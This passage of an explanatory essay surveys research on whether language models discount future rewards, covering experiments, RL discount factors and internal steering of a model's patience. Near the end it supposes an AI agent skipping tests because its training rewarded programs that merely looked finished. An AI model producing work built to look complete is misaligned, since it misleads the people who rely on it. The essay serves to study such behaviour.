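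Richard Taylor, in a passage that Greene quotes, imagined an eternal being whose greatest wish is to build a temple. After ages of work it succeeds, and Taylor saw nothing ahead of it but "infinite boredom." If the being were incapable of boredom, it would not suffer, but it might have no reason to do anything more, depending on what it wanted. Scheffler thinks that valuing something normally means seeing reasons to preserve it. If the being wanted the temple to stand, and not merely to have built it, it would have work to do for as long as the temple could need repairs.

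## What time preferences do language models show?

Researchers have no immortal being to test, but they can offer choices between earlier and later rewards to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models do not age, so a copy works as well in its third year as on its first day. They are only a partial test of how a non-ageing agent would treat the future, because they are trained to predict text that ageing, mortal people wrote. If a model chooses $100 today over $120 in a year, it may just be reproducing the choice those people would make.

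It is also debatable whether language models have preferences at all. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses "preferences" only to describe patterns in what models choose, and takes no position on whether they experience anything. Discount rates can describe a model's choices in the same limited sense.

### What could count as an ending?

One candidate is the end of a conversation. Unless the developer has added some form of memory, nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. But the same model may be running thousands of other conversations at the same time, and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, don't change when one ends.

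Retirement, when a developer stops running a model, looks more like death. But it is reversible as long as someone keeps the weights, and if the developer has published them, nobody can be sure of retiring every copy. When a newer model replaces an older one, the newer model is a little like an heir, because it may have learned from much of the same text and may carry on the same work.

These endings imply very different discount rates, so the survival arithmetic makes no single prediction for a language model. If a model has an even chance of being retired within a year, the arithmetic gives a rate of about 69% a year. If only the end of the conversation matters, the model should give no weight to any payment that arrives afterwards. If a successor's work counts as much as its own, the model has little reason to discount because of retirement or replacement. In any case, the models in these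 experiments never receive the money.

### Setting a horizon in training

Developers can build a time horizon into the training itself. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and changes so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The training algorithm usually tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) the discount factor per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ of its value, or about 37%.

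| γ | Value kept after 100 steps | Value kept after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A discount factor of γ = 0.99 has the same mathematical effect as a 1% chance of dying at each step, as in Blanchard's model of people who do not age. The length of the horizon in ordinary time depends on what counts as a step, which could be a fragment of a word, a move in a game or a day of trading.

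Training is also usually divided into episodes, such as one game or one answer to a user. Rewards that come after an episode ends normally don't count, so training has a finite horizon even when the developer sets the discount factor γ to 1.

The trained model need not share the time horizon set by the discount factor, γ, which determines how much credit the training algorithm gives each action for later rewards. Suppose a developer trains a model to write retirement plans, and a grader scores each plan a few seconds after the model finishes it. If the grader favours plans that work out well over forty years, the model will learn to write far-sighted plans, even though the reward comes almost at once. If the grader favours quick fixes, the model will learn to write short-sighted plans, even with γ = 1.

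A low γ can still affect what a model learns. If an action pays off only after 1,000 steps, training with γ = 0.99 will hardly reinforce it, and the model may never learn to take it. But what a model learns in one kind of task may not affect how it answers a question about money. Language models learn most of what they know about money and waiting from predicting text, before any reinforcement learning begins.

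### Are models more patient than people?

Early models seemed much less patient than people. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number up to three years after that. GPT-3.5 ignored the size of the later reward and was no more willing to wait three extra years for 27,000 tokens than for 1,157. GPT-4 responded to the amounts but was still less patient than people, even when it explained its reasoning before choosing. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested also discounted more steeply than people.

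*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, June 2026) found that models discounted future money less steeply than people do. It used a standard 27-question test of choices between sooner and later money. The models' hyperbolic discount rates were between a third and an eighth of the human rate of about 0.013 per day. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today to a person and $89 to $95 to a model.

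The 2026 study used a different test, and its detailed work was on a small model from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B, so its results don't show that language models have become more patient since 2023. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made this 4-billion-parameter model more impatient but an 8-billion-parameter one more patient.

Researchers also disagree about whether models discount in an orderly way. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months, and found that a hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely and that the fit was better in larger models. The paper infers that these models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of the curve alone can't show that, because a hyperbola can also be steep. With a discount rate (k) of 1 per month, $1,000 in five years would be worth only $16 now. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay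 and the extra payment for waiting, and found that most models, including several that reason before answering, did not respond to these changes in the regular way that discounting requires.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked each model the same question about hyperbolic discounting 100 times. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the typical human answer every time, and Llama 3 70B gave it 93 times. GPT-4 gave the consistent, "rational" answer every time. A hundred people would rarely all agree, so each model's responses are better seen as one answer repeated than as the views of 100 participants. The models may also have encountered the question in training, since it came from an example in Frederick and colleagues' well-known review. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

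### Telling a model to be patient

If a model has a time preference of its own, it should be fairly hard to change with a single sentence. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on 12 models with a task adapted from experiments on people. The models chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13 over eight questions. The researchers told the models to be future-oriented in some trials and present-oriented in others.

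Only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, came close to changing their answers as much as the task allowed. Both are designed to reason before they answer. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial. The answers of GPT-4o and a small Llama model were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare such models to random number generators.

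DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini became more patient when told to act as a finance minister, and less patient when told to imagine living through a disaster. They gave patient answers when told to act as an AI, and Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that these models regard themselves as future-oriented. But the models may have been playing another role, since people often write about AI as calculating and unemotional, much as they write about finance ministers.

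The study was meant to compare models with people, but its task is too coarse to do this well. A model that prefers 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents in one week could have any discount rate from zero to about 89% a year. That range includes both a perfectly patient agent, at 0%, and the typical human participant, at 36%.

### Looking for work with a chance of dying

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) inferred models' patience from a job-search problem. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and a job offer each day. It can accept the offered wage for life or wait for a better one. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage the model accepts implies a discount factor.

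For most of the eight models in this part of the study, the average discount factor was between 0.2 and 0.8 per period. If a period is a day, as in the job version, these values are implausibly low. At 0.8 a day, $1,000 in a week is worth $210 now, and at 0.2 it is worth about a cent. A person who discounts at 36% a year has a daily factor of 0.999.

The models were probably bad at working out the value of waiting. Nearly all of them sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit they were already receiving, which is a mistake however patient the worker is. The wording of the problem also had a large effect. When the researchers described it as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset, the discount factor rose by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and fell by 0.38 for Microsoft's Phi 4.

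The task is especially relevant to mortality because the job version states the chance that "you die" in any period. A higher chance of dying should make a worker accept a lower wage. It made no significant difference in seven of the eight models, and the eighth, OLMo 2, held out for a slightly higher wage. This suggests that the models did not work out how the risk of death should affect their choice, even when the prompt gave the numbers. Their low implied discount factors weaken this evidence, because an agent that already gives tomorrow half the weight of today has little reason to react to a small extra risk. The prompt also described the risk of a fictional worker dying, rather than any risk to the model itself.

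### Finding time preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used activation patching to find which internal components of Qwen3-4B affect its choices. They ran the model on prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's activity from one run into another, and checked how much the choice changed. The components with the largest effect were in the middle and upper layers, especially layer 24.

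They then added a pattern of activity associated with long-term choices to layer 22. This multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one in multiple-choice questions by about 3.4. In open-ended writing, the model shifted its focus from urgent problems to long-term strategy. Subtracting such a pattern had the reverse effect. Effects in both formats would be surprising if the model's choices were only a reaction to the wording of one question.

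However, the same model did badly when it had to use a time horizon. The researchers gave it a deadline of one to five years and offered it a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Only the first could arrive in time, but the model picked the second 47% to 53% of the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options and almost not at all on the size of the later reward. Among the 29 other models they tested, only leading ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, were right at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did this by using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

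Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found a direction in models' internal activity that separates cautious choices from risky ones. Pushing a model towards risk-seeking also made it more patient, whereas in people, they report, patience tends to go with caution.

### Imitation, preference or artefact?

Language models could give human-like answers about time preference because they imitate human text, because they have a stable preference, or because of how researchers ask the question. Imitation and a stable preference are compatible, since a model could learn from human writing to discount future rewards and then do so consistently. If the answers result from how the question is asked, the human-like pattern should disappear when researchers change details of the prompt that ought not to matter.

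The clearest test of this kind measured preferences about risk rather than time. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. When two investments were identical, nine models strongly favoured one position in the list. Adding a third, clearly worse investment changed how strongly models preferred one of the first two to the other. But the models ranked different investments consistently, and all were risk-averse, some nearly four times as much as others.

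The order of the options matters most when a model is close to indifferent between them. This is a serious problem for measuring discount rates, which depend on the point of indifference. Buchanan and Foster corrected for it by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results. Without such a correction, a measured discount rate may partly reflect which payment was listed first.

Forcing a model to answer can also create an apparent preference. In Mazyaki and colleagues' study, Gemini and Qwen models often declined to choose or stated that they could not express preferences. Goli and Singh avoided such refusals by inserting a line into the conversation in which the model agreed to take part. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies moral dilemmas, lets models answer that two actions are equally good or that the choice depends on the circumstances. Tests of time preference could offer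 similar options.

The best evidence for imitation is that models reproduce human patterns with no obvious connection to their own situation. Goli and Singh found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more patient in German and Mandarin than in languages that mark the future tense more strongly, as some researchers have reported for human speakers. A model has no savings habits that depend on its language, so it probably learned this from text. Cook and colleagues also found that many models recognised the job-search problem as a classic from economics. When they disguised it as a market game to discourage this, the answers changed, but this could be because the wording was new or because the models no longer recalled the textbook.

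A stable preference should survive changes in the wording and order of questions and carry over to new tasks. Qwen3-4B partly meets this standard. When researchers swapped the order of the options, its choices were stable without a deadline but unstable with one. The researchers' change to the model's internals also affected its free writing. Imitation therefore seems the best explanation for models' human-like discounting, while the wording and order of the questions probably explain much of the disagreement about how steep it is.

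Developers may be able to make a model's preferences more stable through training. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched those levels. If this also works for patience, a model's discount rate will depend on what its developer wants, and measuring it will reveal little about how agents that do not age would naturally treat the future.

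### Do choices about money predict behaviour over a long task?

None of these studies compares a model's choices about money with its behavior during a task that takes hours or days. The nearest comparison suggests that the two could differ greatly. Gemma 3 took both Mazyaki and colleagues' test and the job-search test. Every answer allowed in the first test implies that money keeps at least 62% of its value over three weeks. In the job search, Gemma's daily discount factor was roughly 0.8, which would leave about 1% after three weeks.

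*Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the principles models state in general terms from the choices they make in concrete situations, because people's stated and actual preferences often diverge. But even choices in realistic scenarios may not show a model's actual time preferences, because a model that chooses an action in a written scenario does not have to carry it out.

An AI agent can look impatient in a long task for reasons other than time preference. If it writes a large program and skips tests that would save it trouble later, it may be giving little weight to later steps, but it may also have lost track of the plan, or its training may have rewarded programs that merely looked finished. A model that has learned that sensible people save can be patient about money and still skip the tests.

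Researchers could separate these causes by giving an agent programming tasks with different numbers of stages. In each task, testing early would take a fixed amount of effort and save a little at every later stage. The instructions would state both amounts so that the agent did not have to guess them. An agent that cared about later stages would start testing early once a task was long enough for the savings to outweigh the initial effort, and researchers could calculate its discount rate per stage from the length at which it switched. They could then check whether models that wait for money in a questionnaire also switch to early testing at shorter task lengths.
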